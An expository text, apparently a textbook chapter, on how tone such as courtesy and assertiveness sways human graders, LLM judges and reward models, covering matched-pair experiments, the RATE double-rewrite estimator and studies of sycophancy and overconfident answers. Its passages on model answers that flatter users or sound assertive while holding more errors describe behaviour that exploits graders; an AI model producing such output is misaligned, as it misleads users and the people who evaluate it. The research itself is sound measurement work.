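# Tone and Substance in Judging the Cooperativeness and Quality of Language Model Messages

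## Tone, content and cooperation: what a grader is asked to judge

An AI agent that negotiates, answers customers or works alongside other agents does much of that work by sending messages, so its developers need a way to tell good messages from bad ones. They pay people to grade the messages or have a second language model do it for less money. The grades can then determine which system ranks higher, which one a company deploys and what the next one is trained on.

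The *tone* of a message is the manner in which it is written, such as courteous, neutral, blunt, aggressive, hedged or assertive. Its *substance* is what it claims, offers or commits its sender to, together with the actions behind it. A grader asked to assess the substance can respond to the tone instead, perhaps without noticing.

### One sale, four messages

Suppose an agent is selling an item for its owner. The item costs the seller 60 units, the buyer values it at 100, and both sides know both figures. Any price in between leaves both better off. The total gain is 40 units whatever the price, which only determines how they split it. At 95, the seller gains 35 units and the buyer gains 5. At 80, each gains 20.

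The agent sends one of two messages. Either it thanks the buyer warmly and asks for 95, or it writes only "80. That is an even split." Going by payoffs, the curt message is more cooperative, since it leaves the buyer four times as much. A grader who prefers the courteous message may have been swayed by the thanks, or may simply think a seller's agent ought to drive a hard bargain. Because the messages differ in both tone and price, we need two more messages to tell these explanations apart.

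| | Price 80 (seller 20, buyer 20) | Price 95 (seller 35, buyer 5) |
|---|---|---|
| Courteous | "Thank you for your patience with this. Could we say 80? That is an even split." | "Thank you for your patience with this. Could we say 95?" |
| Blunt | "80. That is an even split." | "95." |

The sentence about the even split is a claim, so it belongs to the substance and appears in both messages at 80. It would be false at 95, so neither message includes it there. The two messages in each column make the same offer in different tones. They form a *matched pair*, and a gap between their scores is the effect of tone at that price. The messages in each row have the same tone but differ in substance.

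The original comparison runs along the diagonal, and it mixes the two effects:

score(courteous 95) − score(blunt 80) = [score(courteous 95) − score(blunt 95)] + [score(blunt 95) − score(blunt 80)]

The first bracket is the effect of tone and the second is the effect of substance. The diagonal pair alone gives only their sum. If the sum is zero, the grader may have ignored both differences, or may have rewarded courtesy by exactly as much as it punished the greedy price. The effect of tone may also depend on the offer, since a grader could penalize bluntness in a greedy offer but not in a fair one. This is another reason to fill in all four cells.

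Courtesy here is a *style confound*, a feature of style that changes the score when the substance stays the same, or that varies with the substance so that their effects can't be separated. The example also shows that "cooperative" can describe either language or behaviour. *Cooperative language* expresses goodwill or shared aims, whatever the speaker then does. *Cooperative behaviour* benefits the other party, and can be measured by payoffs, kept promises or information shared. The courteous 95 uses a lot of cooperative language but is not very cooperative behaviour.

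### Graders and what moves a score

Human raters read a message and mark it, usually against written instructions. An *LLM judge* is a language model prompted or specially trained to do the same job. A *reward model* learns from preference data to score responses, and developers use its scores to train other models or select among their outputs. Zhou, Huang and colleagues count both kinds of model as judges in *Toward robust LLM-based judges* (2026). Their "generative" judge writes out its reasoning and verdict, while their "discriminative" judge, the kind used for reward modelling, maps an instruction and a response directly to a score.

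Any of these graders can work *pointwise*, scoring one response on its own, or *pairwise*, choosing the better of two. In the sale, a pointwise grader reading the courteous offer of 95 has no second offer showing that 80 was possible. A pairwise grader can compare the prices of both offers, but also their tones.

*Comparing human and LLM politeness strategies in free production* (Zhao and Hawkins, 2025) describes a case in which human evaluators may have judged tone instead of content. Each scenario stated what a speaker thought of a friend's performance and what the speaker was trying to achieve, and the evaluators chose between a reply written by a person and one written by a model. They chose the model's reply in 66% of trials, and the researchers' analyses of vocabulary and politeness strategies did not explain why. The researchers suggest, as one possible explanation, that evaluators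 overlooked the stated facts and picked whichever reply sounded nicer.

A simple model makes the failure precise. Zhou and colleagues, who use it to build a benchmark of judge bias, divide the properties of a response into task-related quality, *Q*, and task-irrelevant attributes, *Z*, such as tone, length and formatting. Leaving aside the surrounding context, which can also sway a judge, the score of a single response is

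*s* = *f*(*Q*, *Z*)

An ideal grader's score would depend on *Q* alone. *Bias* is a systematic change in the score when *Z* changes and *Q* does not.

Bias is different from getting *Q* wrong. A judge that prefers the answer "7" for the square root of 36 may have failed at arithmetic, and Zhou and colleagues class this as judgement error because no irrelevant feature influenced the verdict. In the sale, a grader who miscalculates and believes that 95 splits the gain evenly has made an error. A grader who works out the split correctly but still adds a point for "thank you" is biased, provided that thanks belong in *Z*. The equation can't settle whether they do, so somebody has to sort the features into *Q* and *Z* before the definition can be applied.

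### Politeness and its measures

Much of the research on tone takes its vocabulary from Brown and Levinson's *Politeness* (1987), a study of Tamil, Tzeltal (a Mayan language of Mexico) and English. Their theory centres on *face*, the public self-image that a person claims. Positive face is the wish that others should approve of that image. Negative face is the wish for "freedom of action and freedom from imposition" (quoted in Soubki, Choi and Rambow, 2024, *Examining Gender and Power on Wikipedia Through Face and Politeness*). Ordinary acts threaten one or the other. Criticism threatens the hearer's positive face, while a request threatens negative face because it obliges the hearer to respond. An offer also puts some pressure on the person who receives it, so naming a price is a small imposition whether the price is 80 or 95.

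Politeness is how a speaker softens such threats, and the theory sorts it into four strategies. The seller's agent can go *bald on-record* and write "95." It can use *positive politeness* to build rapport, as in "You obviously know a good one when you see it, so let's make this work at 95." It can use *negative politeness* to play down the imposition, as in "I'm sorry to ask, but would 95 be possible?" Or it can go *off-record* and only hint, as in "It would be a shame to let this go for much under 100." The choice depends on the power and social distance between the two people and on how much the speaker is asking for. Critics have disputed how universal the theory is, since ideas of tact differ considerably between cultures.

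A grader can borrow one distinction from the theory. Soubki and colleagues stress that the threat to face comes from what the speaker is trying to do, while perceived politeness also depends on how the speaker does it. Even a friendly act such as agreeing can be done coolly. In the roughly 1.3 million sentences they tagged from Wikipedia's discussion pages, administrators' expressions of agreement were automatically scored as polite 4 percentage points less often than those of other editors.

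Danescu-Niculescu-Mizil, Sudhof and colleagues later measured politeness numerically in *A computational approach to politeness with application to social factors* (2013). They collected nearly 11,000 requests from Wikipedia and the question-and-answer site Stack Exchange. Five annotators, all resident in the United States, rated each request on a slider from "very impolite" to "very polite". The researchers put the annotators' ratings on a common scale and averaged them, so that a typical request scored 0, with a standard deviation of 0.7. Requests that expressed gratitude averaged 0.87, those with "could you" or "would you" averaged 0.47, and those with a direct opening, such as "So can you retrieve it or not?", averaged −0.43. Requests with "please" in mid-sentence averaged 0.49, compared with −0.30 when it started a sentence.

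They also trained a classifier to tell the most polite quarter of requests from the least polite quarter. On Wikipedia, it was right 84% of the time, compared with 87% for people. When trained on Wikipedia and applied to Stack Exchange, it was right 68% of the time, compared with 81% for people and 50% for guessing.

That is decent performance on an easy version of the problem, because the middle half of the requests was left out. In the middle of the Wikipedia data, all five annotators agreed on whether a request was polite in only 3% to 8% of cases. The corpus also consists entirely of two-sentence requests that end in a question mark, so using this classifier to score "80. That is an even split." would be an extrapolation.

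More recent work uses language models as annotators. Zhao and Hawkins had two models label replies with the politeness theory's strategies and then checked the labels by hand. They found that models kept hedging and being indirect even when the feedback was favourable, whereas people tended to stop. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Language as Trait, Politeness as Strategy*, tested their own language-model labeller. It matched the human label on 91% of the 43 rewritten messages whose strategy two researchers had agreed on. Agreement fell to 70% on data from Zhao and Hawkins, where the labeller identified only 1 of 14 off-record remarks. Li and colleagues attribute the gap to the annotators of that data having known what the speaker really thought. This is plausible, because "It was interesting" is a veiled criticism only to somebody who knows that the speaker was bored. If they are right,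 part of what these measures try to capture isn't in the text.

Studies often let "politeness" stand for several things that can come apart:

- *Politeness* is care for the hearer's face. Brown and Levinson count both "polite friendliness and polite formality", so a perfectly polite letter can be icy.
- *Warmth* is apparent goodwill towards the hearer. Old friends can be warm and rude in the same breath.
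- *Sentiment* is the emotional colour of the wording. "Regrettably, the price is 80" is gloomy news of a fair offer.
- *Assertiveness* is the confidence of the wording, whether or not the content warrants it.

The 2013 measure mixes politeness with sentiment and assertiveness. Its politeness markers include positive and negative words, which express sentiment, and hedges, which lower assertiveness. Phrases such as "in fact" count towards impoliteness, with an average of −0.38. A writer who edits a message to raise its politeness score may therefore also make it more cheerful and less confident, and a grader's response to the edit could come from any of these changes. Such qualities tend to vary together in ordinary writing. *Style is NOT a single variable* (2019), which uses texts annotated for 15 styles at once, reports that impoliteness and offensiveness are correlated. This is a reason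 to vary the qualities one at a time in an experiment, since they seldom vary separately in everyday text.

### Where tone is part of the substance

In real messages, tone can change what an offer conveys, so the table for the sale example does not fully separate the two. "Could we say 95?" suggests that the seller might accept less, which a bare "95." does not, so a buyer would be sensible to read the polite version as the softer position.

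Adding "take it or leave it" makes the blunt message sound ruder, but it can also change the content. If the seller means it, the phrase is a commitment to stop bargaining, and a buyer who says no loses the deal. A grader who marks that message down as uncooperative may be reading it correctly.

Hedges similarly change the meaning of a claim. A battery that dies after 18 months refutes "The battery will last two years" but not "The battery will probably last two years". Yet hedging is a standard way to make a claim more polite. *From Theories on Styles to their Transfer in Text* (2021), a survey of methods for rewriting text in another style, illustrates the politeness task by turning "You are wrong" into "I think you might be mistaken", which is more polite but also commits the speaker to less.

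An insult is a harder case because it may be the thing being judged. Soubki and colleagues class insults with criticism as acts that threaten positive face, so under this theory an insult is part of what a speaker does. If the question is whether a customer-service agent abused a customer, removing the insult changes the substance.

Li and colleagues have evidence on how often the separation fails in practice. Their agents play Werewolf, a game in which villagers try to identify the hidden werewolves by talking, and the software stores the content of each utterance (such as who accuses whom) separately from its wording. A language model reworded the utterances in each of the four politeness strategies, with instructions to keep the evidence and the degree of certainty. Automatic checks rejected rewrites that changed the content. Two members of the research team then judged the 49 rewrites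 that passed, without knowing which strategy each was meant to show.

| Strategy | Rewrites | Both researchers judged the meaning kept |
|---|---|---|
| Negative politeness | 13 | 92% |
| Positive politeness | 13 | 85% |
| Bald on-record | 10 | 70% |
| Off-record | 13 | 8% |

The samples are tiny, and the interval for the bald rewrites runs from 35% to 93%. The off-record result is still clear, with an interval whose upper end is 36%. It is also expected, because a hint leaves its point unsaid. The good result for negative politeness is more surprising, since hedging is one of its main tools. The instruction to preserve certainty probably helped. "Could I ask you to vote for player 3?" softens the imposition without weakening any claim, whereas "player 3 might be a werewolf" weakens the claim itself.

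More importantly, the two researchers agreed well on which strategy a message used (Cohen's kappa of 0.77, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement) but barely better than chance on whether it had kept its meaning (0.14). One saw losses of meaning far more often than the other. The definition of bias requires *Q* to stay fixed while *Z* changes, and these two careful readers of short messages could hardly agree on when that was so.

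Whether tone is a confound therefore depends on what the score is supposed to measure. If it measures how the seller divides the gain, courtesy belongs in *Z* and should not affect the score. If it measures customer service, courtesy is part of *Q* and should count. The same is true of confidence. Zhou and colleagues illustrate assertiveness bias with the answer "Undoubtedly, 0.11 is greater than 0.9", where the first word adds nothing to the arithmetic. In a weather forecast, "undoubtedly" would be a claim about probability, and the forecaster should be judged on it.

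An instruction such as "rate how cooperative this message is" leaves the grader to decide whether to judge tone, content or both. One grader may give the courteous offer of 95 high marks because its thanks distracted them from a bad price. Another may give it the same marks because they took the question to be about language, in which case the marks are correct. The scores are identical, so statistics on the scores alone cannot show which grader made a mistake.

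## How to test whether tone changes a score

The obvious test is to collect graded messages, sort them into polite and blunt, and subtract one average score from the other:

naive effect = average score of polite messages − average score of blunt messages

People who take care to be polite often take care over other things too, so comparing the average scores of polite and blunt messages can mislead. Suppose a grader ignores tone and gives 8 points to any message that explains its offer and 5 to any that doesn't. If 80% of the polite messages contain an explanation but only 30% of the blunt ones do, the polite messages average 7.4 and the blunt ones 5.9. The comparison then shows a tone effect of 1.5 points when there is none. Collecting more messages makes the estimate more precise but doesn't correct this error. Differences in length or correctness can mislead in the same way.

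In this example, the problem is easy to fix by comparing tones separately for messages with and without an explanation. Both tones average 8 with an explanation and 5 without one, so tone has no effect within either group. Statisticians call this adjusting for a confounder, and regression on observed votes uses the same idea. Adjustment works only for recorded confounders, and it needs both tones in every group. If the data contain no blunt fair offers, no adjustment can show how the grader would score one.

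Pryzant, Card and colleagues (2020), in *Causal Effects of Linguistic Properties*, tried to adjust for all the remaining text at once. One of their questions was whether a polite complaint gets a faster response. They distinguished the tone the writer intends from the tone the reader perceives, because the reader's perception affects the response. The effects of intended and perceived tone are the same if readers perceive the intended tone, if the text contains everything that links perceived tone with the outcome, and if polite and impolite tones both occur with every kind of content.

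An analyst rarely knows what tone readers perceived and uses a classifier's label instead. If the effect of tone is constant, wrong labels shrink the estimate to 1 − ε₀ − ε₁ times the true effect, where ε₀ is the share of "polite" labels that are wrong and ε₁ is the share of "blunt" labels that are wrong. If 20% of the labels in each group are wrong, a true effect of 1 point is estimated as 0.6. In experiments on Amazon reviews with simulated sales, Pryzant and colleagues found that estimates could become unreliable when the labels were less than 80% accurate. The politeness classifier that Danescu-Niculescu-Mizil and colleagues trained on Wikipedia was less than 80% accurate on Stack Exchange.

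### The matched-pair experiment

An experimenter who controls the wording can avoid most of these problems. The first step is to record the substance separately from any wording. For the fair offer in the sale, the record would include the price of 80, the claim that this is an even split, and the fact that there is no deadline or threat to walk away. In the Werewolf study by Li and colleagues, the software keeps such a record, and a rewritten message has to name the same players, refer to the same statements and recommend the same action as the original.

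Next, the experimenter words the same record in each tone. One blunt message in the Werewolf study begins "P1, vote to execute P2 today", while the polite version begins "P1, let's stick together on this one and vote to execute P2 today". Both then give the same reason. The polite version is seven words longer, though, so a grader that favors longer messages would also prefer it. Extra versions with matched lengths can separate the effect of tone from that of length.

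Adding a neutral paraphrase is useful because rewording alone can affect judgements. Li and colleagues also compared simple with elaborate vocabulary. Elaborate wording changed 3.9 percentage points more votes than a neutral paraphrase did, but only 1.8 points more than the untouched text. The apparent effect was therefore about twice as large with the paraphrase as the baseline, although neither difference was statistically significant after correction for the number of tests.

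Readers who don't know the intended tone should then say which tone they perceive. In the Werewolf study, both researchers recognised the intended tone in all of the bald rewrites, 92% of the positively polite ones, 77% of the negatively polite ones and 69% of the off-record ones. If readers can't tell that a message is polite, a finding of no effect is weak evidence that politeness doesn't change the score.

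Other readers should check the substance, preferably without seeing the original. They can write down the price, the reasons and any commitments they find, and the experimenter can compare their notes with the record. Li and colleagues automated this in a pilot for their vocabulary study, where a parser had to recover the record from the rewrite alone. The parser and their other checks together correctly classified about 98% or more of the 315 test rewrites, some of which the team had deliberately broken. But planted errors may be easier to catch than natural ones. Many of the politeness rewrites passed lighter checks even though at least one of the two human readers thought they had lost their meaning.

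When two attempts to rewrite an utterance failed, the Werewolf software sent the original wording. This happened for 11.0% of utterances in the all-blunt condition and 1.3% in the all-polite condition, so any effect of bluntness would look about a tenth smaller than it was. Dropping the failed pairs avoids this, but leaves only the messages that are easy to make blunt.

The grader should receive messages in random order, and a pairwise grader should see each pair in both orders in case it favours a position. The grader should also score some unchanged messages twice as a control. When Li and colleagues replayed days of the game without rewriting anything, 16% of the other players' votes changed, compared with 17% with blunt rewrites. Without the control, an experimenter could have attributed the full 17% to bluntness.

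A grader who gives every message a 7 would pass any test for indifference to tone, so the experiment also needs pairs in which the tone stays fixed and the substance gets worse. *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (2025) describes a way to produce these pairs by having a language model degrade one chosen quality of an answer while changing as little else as possible. The results are only approximations, since nobody can change exactly one quality of a text without changing anything else.

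### Tie-breaks and reversals

Judging matched pairs side by side can show that a grader prefers courtesy, but not how strongly. Suppose Ann and Bob both score an offer of 80 two points higher than an offer of 95, but Ann adds 0.1 points for courtesy and Bob adds 2.5. Both would choose the courteous message when the offers are the same, but only Bob would score a courteous offer of 95 above a curt offer of 80.

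| Comparison | Ann | Bob |
|---|---|---|
| Courteous 80 against blunt 80 | Courteous wins by 0.1 | Courteous wins by 2.5 |
| Courteous 95 against blunt 80 | Blunt wins by 1.9 | Courteous wins by 0.5 |

When prices are equal, both graders always prefer the courteous message. They differ only in the crossed comparison, where the better offer has the worse tone. Ann picks the better offer, because she uses tone only as a *tie-break* between equal offers. Bob picks the more courteous message, which is a *reversal* because he lets tone outweigh substance. A tie-break may be reasonable, since a buyer loses nothing by taking the friendlier of two identical offers.

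A reversal occurs whenever the points for tone exceed the gap in substance, so its frequency depends on the pairs the experimenter picks. Running the crossed comparison at several prices is more useful because it measures how large a price difference courtesy can offset. If the graders' points fall at a constant rate as the price rises from 80 to 95, each extra unit of price lowers the score by 2/15 of a point. Courtesy then offsets 0.75 units of price for Ann and 18.75 for Bob. Bob would let a polite seller keep almost half of the 40-unit gain without marking the message down.

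It also helps to let graders declare a tie. A forced choice turns even the faintest preference into a win.

### RATE: rewriting the message twice

Writing matched pairs by hand is slow, so researchers increasingly ask language models to do it. *RATE* (Reber, Richardson and colleagues, 2025), short for Rewrite-based Attribute Treatment Estimator, shows how this can go wrong and proposes a correction. The method measures how a reward model responds to any attribute with two states, such as long or short, and it applies to tone if we treat each message as polite or blunt.

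The quantity they want is the *average treatment effect*, a term from the analysis of medical trials:

ATE = E[*R*(*X*, *Y*(1)) − *R*(*X*, *Y*(0))]

Here *X* is the prompt, *R* is the score, and *Y*(1) and *Y*(0) are polite and blunt versions of a message that match in every other respect. E stands for the average over all messages. We can also average only over messages that were originally polite (the effect on the treated, ATT) or originally blunt (the effect on the untreated, ATU). The two averages can differ, since removing courtesy from a polite message might lower its score more than adding courtesy to a blunt one would raise it.

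If a language model rewrites each message in the opposite tone, the difference between the two scores may not be due to tone alone, because the rewriter changes other things as well. Reber and colleagues found that GPT-4o corrected typos even when they told it to change only the requested feature. One film review full of typos began with a vowel and scored −7.6. Rewritten to begin with a consonant, it scored −5.6, so comparing only these two versions would suggest that an opening vowel lowers the score by two points. But when they had the model rewrite the new version to begin with a vowel again, it still scored −5.6. The two rewrites, both free of typos, show no effect of the opening vowel, as we'd expect for such a trivial feature.

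RATE makes this second comparison for every message. Take an invented case in which a polite original scores 8.0, its blunt rewrite 7.0, and the blunt version rewritten as polite 7.6:

single-rewrite estimate = 8.0 − 7.0 = 1.0

RATE estimate = 7.6 − 7.0 = 0.6

The remaining 0.4 is the difference in score between the original and the polite version that has been through the rewriter twice. The rewriter may have flattened a vivid phrase. Both rewrites would then lack the phrase, so its loss wouldn't affect the comparison between them.

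The full procedure has four steps:

1. Label each message polite or blunt.
2. Rewrite each polite message as blunt, then rewrite the result as polite. Subtract the blunt score from the new polite score.
3. Rewrite each blunt message as polite, then rewrite the result as blunt. Subtract the new blunt score from the polite score.
4. Average the differences within each group to get the ATT and the ATU, and combine them in proportion to the size of the groups to get the ATE.

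Suppose a blunt message scores 6.5, its polite rewrite scores 7.3, and the version rewritten as blunt scores 6.8. The message contributes the difference between the two rewrites, 7.3 − 6.8 = 0.5, because the calculation doesn't use the scores of original messages. If three quarters of the original messages are polite, with an average difference of 0.6, and the rest are blunt, with an average difference of 0.5, the average treatment effect (ATE) is 0.75 × 0.6 + 0.25 × 0.5 = 0.575.

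To justify this, Reber and colleagues divide a message into three parts. Here, these are its tone *T* (1 for polite, 0 for blunt), the features *U* that the rewriter doesn't change, such as topic, and the features *ξ* that it may change, such as spelling. They then make two assumptions.

- **Direction doesn't matter.** After a rewrite, the disturbed features follow the same probability distribution whether the rewriter was making the message polite or blunt.
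- **The score is additive.** It splits into *R*(*X*, *T*, *U*, *ξ*) = *A*(*X*, *T*, *U*) + *B*(*X*, *ξ*), so the value of good spelling doesn't depend on the tone.

For a polite original, write *ξ*′ for the disturbed features after one rewrite and *ξ*″ for those after two. The expected difference is

[*A*(*X*, 1, *U*) + E *B*(*X*, *ξ*″)] − [*A*(*X*, 0, *U*) + E *B*(*X*, *ξ*′)] = *A*(*X*, 1, *U*) − *A*(*X*, 0, *U*)

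The two *B* terms cancel because *ξ*′ and *ξ*″ have the same distribution. The remainder equals the effect of tone on the original message because, under additivity, that message's own spelling would add the same amount to both of its versions.

The theorem also requires the scores to be bounded and the messages to be drawn independently from a population containing both tones. The estimates of the ATT, ATU and ATE are then unbiased, and their typical error shrinks in proportion to 1/√*n*, so quadrupling the number of messages halves it. Reber and colleagues claim only that the assumptions are sufficient and that imperfect rewrites *can* give a correct answer, not that they will do so on any particular dataset.

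Their experiments test the method in cases where they roughly know the right answer. For the vowel test, they added typos only to film reviews that began with a vowel. As the share of misspelled words rose, the naive and single-rewrite estimates fell further below zero, while the RATE estimate stayed close to zero.

They also measured the effect of review length on a sentiment classifier's score. This effect should be about zero. Using roughly 9,000 reviews, they raised the share of positive reviews that were long from 50% to 100% and lowered the share of negative reviews that were long to match. The naive estimate varied widely, the single-rewrite estimate stayed small but became steadily more negative, and RATE's estimate barely changed. With 5,148 responses from HelpSteer, a dataset of human ratings, they varied how often helpful answers were also complex. The effect of helpfulness on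 a reward model's score should not depend on that mix, and RATE's estimate stayed much closer to constant than the naive one.

For several leading reward models, the naive method estimated much larger effects of length than RATE did, so the researchers suggested that "length bias" may be mostly an artefact of naive evaluation. RATE is also cheap, as rewriting 25,000 film reviews twice cost about $60.

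### When making a message blunt also changes its content

For tone, the assumption that errors don't depend on the direction of the rewrite is hard to believe. Li and colleagues report that blunt rewrites failed their content checks far more often than polite ones, mostly because the rewriter had trimmed a justification.

Whether this biases the estimate depends on the second rewrite. If a polite message gives a reason that the blunt rewrite drops and the second rewrite can't restore, both rewrites lack the reason and the loss cancels. That loss might even account for the 0.4 in the example above. But if the rewriter adds a reason whenever it makes a message polite and deletes it whenever it makes one blunt, only the polite version has a reason, and RATE counts the value of that reason as an effect of politeness.

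Hedges are likely to behave in this second way, with the rewriter adding "probably" to make a message polite and deleting it to make one blunt. If the hedge raises the grader's score by 0.2 points, then 0.2 of the estimated 0.6 comes from the weaker claim. Li and colleagues left negative politeness out of their main experiment for this reason.

Somebody has to read the first rewrite to catch such problems, because comparing the original with the second rewrite, which is meant to reverse the first, can miss them. Reber and colleagues, for example, asked for a more negative version of a text about what a criminal justice degree is "able to" do, and the rewriter changed the phrase to "unable to". The second rewrite changed it back. The original scored 0.107 and the second rewrite 0.109, almost the same, but the first rewrite, which scored 0.039, makes the opposite claim.

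Additivity can also fail. For example, courtesy might add 0.2 points to a message that gives reasons and 0.6 to one that doesn't. If the rewriter removes the reasons from every message, RATE will estimate the effect of courtesy at 0.6. That is correct for the rewritten messages but three times too large for the agent's actual messages, which give reasons.

Reber and colleagues noticed that when a response was phrased as a question, the rewriter often answered it instead of rewriting it, and they had to add an instruction against this. Negotiation messages such as "Could we say 80?" would be likely to cause the same problem.

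### Comparing rewrites with human choices, and editing in both directions

A score that rises with courtesy might match what people want. Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, used RATE's double rewrite to build pairs for length, list formatting, jargon, sycophancy and vagueness, and had three people judge each of 100 pairs per feature. They report *skew*, the share of pairs in which a model prefers the version with more of the feature, and *miscalibration*, the share in which the model's choice differs from that of the human majority.

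We need to measure both how often a model chooses the flattering version (its skew) and how often it disagrees with people (its miscalibration), because a model and a group of people could each choose the flattering version half the time and still disagree on every pair. The reward models' skew towards sycophancy was close to the human figure, but their miscalibration was substantial. The LLM judges chose the sycophantic version roughly 75–85% of the time, compared with about 50% for people. For list formatting, reward models disagreed with people on only about 15% of pairs, since people also liked lists.

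These figures are limited as evidence about tone. Skew ignores the size of the score gap, so it can't distinguish Ann from Bob. The substance may also have changed along with the tone. In Bharadwaj and colleagues' example of sycophancy, the plain answer says that research supports the benefits of exercise, while the flattering one credits the user's "insightful question". Someone who preferred the plain answer might have done so because it mentioned research.

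In *RewardExplainer*, He, Wu and colleagues (2026) train a language model to propose reasons why a reward model scored one response above another, rather than fixing the list of features in advance. To test a reason, they add the named feature to the lower-scoring response and remove it from the higher-scoring one. The reason passes if the first edit raises the score and the second lowers it.

In one of their examples, about the colour produced by mixing red and blue, the proposed reason was "concise, direct wording instead of conversational filler". Making the chatty answer more direct raised its score by 0.48, and making the direct answer chattier lowered its score by 1.20. The more direct version scored higher in both cases, but the second edit changed the score by more than twice as much.

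On 300 new pairs scored by a reward model called FsfairX, 48% of the best explainer's reasons passed in both directions, compared with 36% for GPT-4o without the training. Yet a judge given that explainer's reasons could identify the higher-scoring response 92% of the time. A feature can reliably accompany high scores without raising them, which is also why the naive test fails.

Each of these edits is a single rewrite, so they have the problem that RATE addresses, which is that rewriting can itself change a score. If rewriting lowers a score by 0.4 points and courtesy raises it by 0.6, removing courtesy lowers the score by 1.0 but adding it raises the score by only 0.2. The average of these two amounts is the correct 0.6, provided that rewriting has the same effect on both kinds of message. If courtesy raised the score by only 0.3, adding it through a rewrite would *lower* the score by 0.1,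 and a real effect would fail the test.

He and colleagues try to limit this problem by pointing the rewriter to short phrases and telling it not to fix mistakes elsewhere. On a scale of 1 to 10, GPT-5-mini gave their removals an average of 9.3 for rewrite quality, compared with 8.0 for removals made without that guidance. GPT-5-mini had also written the edits, but a second model, GPT-4.1-mini, preferred the guided removals too.

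They also build crossed pairs for retraining. They keep the response people preferred and add a suspected superficial feature to the one people rejected. GPT-4o then checks that the preferred response still has the better substance and that only the rejected one has the feature. For the reward model RM-Mistral-7B, they found six such features and sampled 500 pairs for each. Of these 3,000 pairs, 775 passed the checks and a length limit. If a reward model scores the altered response in a pair higher, that counts as a reversal.

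Their examples show how easily a change of style can add a claim. To make an answer more assertive, they change "You can expect around 70% accuracy" to "You should expect around 70% accuracy", which is close to a pure change of tone. To make an answer sound credible through precise uncertainty, they add that it holds "with roughly 80–90% confidence". Nothing in the prompt supports that figure, so a grader who reacts to it may be reacting to an invented fact.

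## How tone sways human graders

Developers often use human judgements as the standard for automatic graders, but tone sways people too. Years before anyone graded a chatbot, psychologists had described two habits that can cause this error.

### The halo effect and the confidence heuristic

The *halo effect* occurs when an overall impression of someone influences judgements of their particular qualities. In *The Halo Effect*, Nisbett and Wilson (1977) tested this by filming two seven-minute interviews with the same psychology instructor, a Belgian who spoke English with a fairly pronounced accent. He was warm and enthusiastic in one, and cold and distrustful of his students in the other. Each of 118 students at the University of Michigan watched one version. Those who saw the warm version liked him more and also rated his looks, mannerisms and accent more highly. About half of them found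 the accent appealing, while the great majority of those who saw the cold version found it irritating.

The instructor might have smiled more in the warm interview and so looked better. To check, Nisbett and Wilson showed the interviews without sound to another 34 students, who rated his looks and mannerisms almost the same in both. The silent films couldn't rule out a change in his accent.

Most of the students the researchers questioned denied that liking or disliking the instructor had affected their other ratings. Those who had seen the cold version believed that his looks, mannerisms and accent had made them dislike him, but the experiment showed the reverse. Asking graders whether tone influenced them is therefore a poor way to find out.

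The two interviews also differed in substance. The warm instructor said he encouraged discussion, while the cold one set weekly quizzes because he didn't trust students to do the reading. That's a fair reason to dislike him, but it has nothing to do with his accent. *When You're Hot, You're Hot!* reports a similar experiment in which researchers simply told students that a lecturer was warm or cold. Students who believed he was warm rated him a more effective teacher. Graders of messages have to judge something much closer to a teacher's effectiveness than to his accent.

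The *confidence heuristic* is the assumption that a more confident speaker knows more and is right more often. Price and Stone (2004), in *Intuitive evaluation of likelihood judgment producers*, asked college students to evaluate two fictional financial advisers who had estimated how likely various stocks were to rise. One adviser's probabilities were reasonably accurate and the other's were too extreme. In all three experiments, the students tended to prefer the overconfident adviser. They also thought he knew more and, in the third experiment, that he had made more correct calls.

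Suppose both advisers predict that the same ten stocks will rise, and seven do. One gave each stock a 70% chance and the other gave each 95%. They made equally many correct calls, but the first adviser's probabilities were better. We can measure this by the average squared difference between the forecast and the outcome (1 for a rise, 0 for a fall), where lower is better:

moderate adviser: 0.7 × (1 − 0.7)² + 0.3 × (0 − 0.7)² = 0.21

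overconfident adviser: 0.7 × (1 − 0.95)² + 0.3 × (0 − 0.95)² ≈ 0.27

The figure of 95% is a claim, so confidence here is part of the substance. The students preferred the adviser who claimed too much, so they were not judging by tone alone.

### Why graders rely on tone

Noticing tone takes no effort, whereas checking a claim can take research. For *Human Feedback Is Not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) paid crowdworkers £0.60 to check a pair of model responses for errors and told them to look up facts on Wikipedia or Google. Median pay across all their tasks was a little over £13 an hour. At that rate, £0.60 pays for less than three minutes, and a how-to guide can contain more claims than anyone could look up in that time.

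Relying on tone can be sensible when a grader can't check the answers. If 80% of confident answers and 60% of hedged answers are correct, the grader should trust a confident answer more. Once the grader has checked an answer, its tone gives no further evidence of whether it is correct. Tone is also a useful cue only while confident answers are more likely to be correct. A person who bluffs risks their reputation, but a developer can make a model sound sure of everything with one line of instructions.

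### Assertive answers and overlooked errors

Hosking and colleagues gave models instructions of this kind, but first tested whether graders could judge one quality at a time. They collected 900 news summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides from four models and from human writers. One group of crowdworkers marked each text for ten kinds of error, and another scored its overall quality from 1 to 5. Refusing to answer lowered the quality score most. Factual errors lowered it much less, as we'd expect if people seldom checked the facts.

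Some pairs included a *distractor*, a response that the same model had written to a different prompt. A distractor is irrelevant, but it should be no more likely than any other response to contain falsehoods. Under the instructions for marking errors, correct but irrelevant information should pass on factuality. Graders rated the distractor below the other response in over 97% of cases, so they were clearly paying attention. But they also marked distractors as less factual and more self-contradictory, so they did not judge these qualities independently, even though each had its own rating box.

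Hosking and colleagues suspect that graders formed a bad first impression and let it affect their other answers, as in the halo effect. The distractors' irrelevance didn't affect the marks for repetition or refusal, so the impression seems to have influenced only some ratings. The factuality marks may instead come from graders misreading the instructions. Someone who has just read a news article about one event may call a summary of another event false because the article doesn't support it. But this doesn't explain why graders also saw more self-contradictions.

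The second experiment varied tone. Five models wrote 1,500 responses, some with a hidden instruction to sound authoritative and others with one to sound cautious and uncertain, as if the model didn't know the topic. Other responses had an instruction to use complex or simple language, or no extra instruction. Crowdworkers supplied 7,200 annotations, including quality checks. Separate groups marked errors, scored quality and rated style.

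Telling a model to sound unsure may change how many mistakes it makes, so the researchers marked 300 of the responses themselves to estimate the true error rate. The table gives the share of responses with a factual error, excluding refusals.

| Hidden instruction | According to crowdworkers | According to the researchers | Gap in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% | 5 |
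| None | 4.3% | 20.3% | 16 |
| Assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% | 22 |

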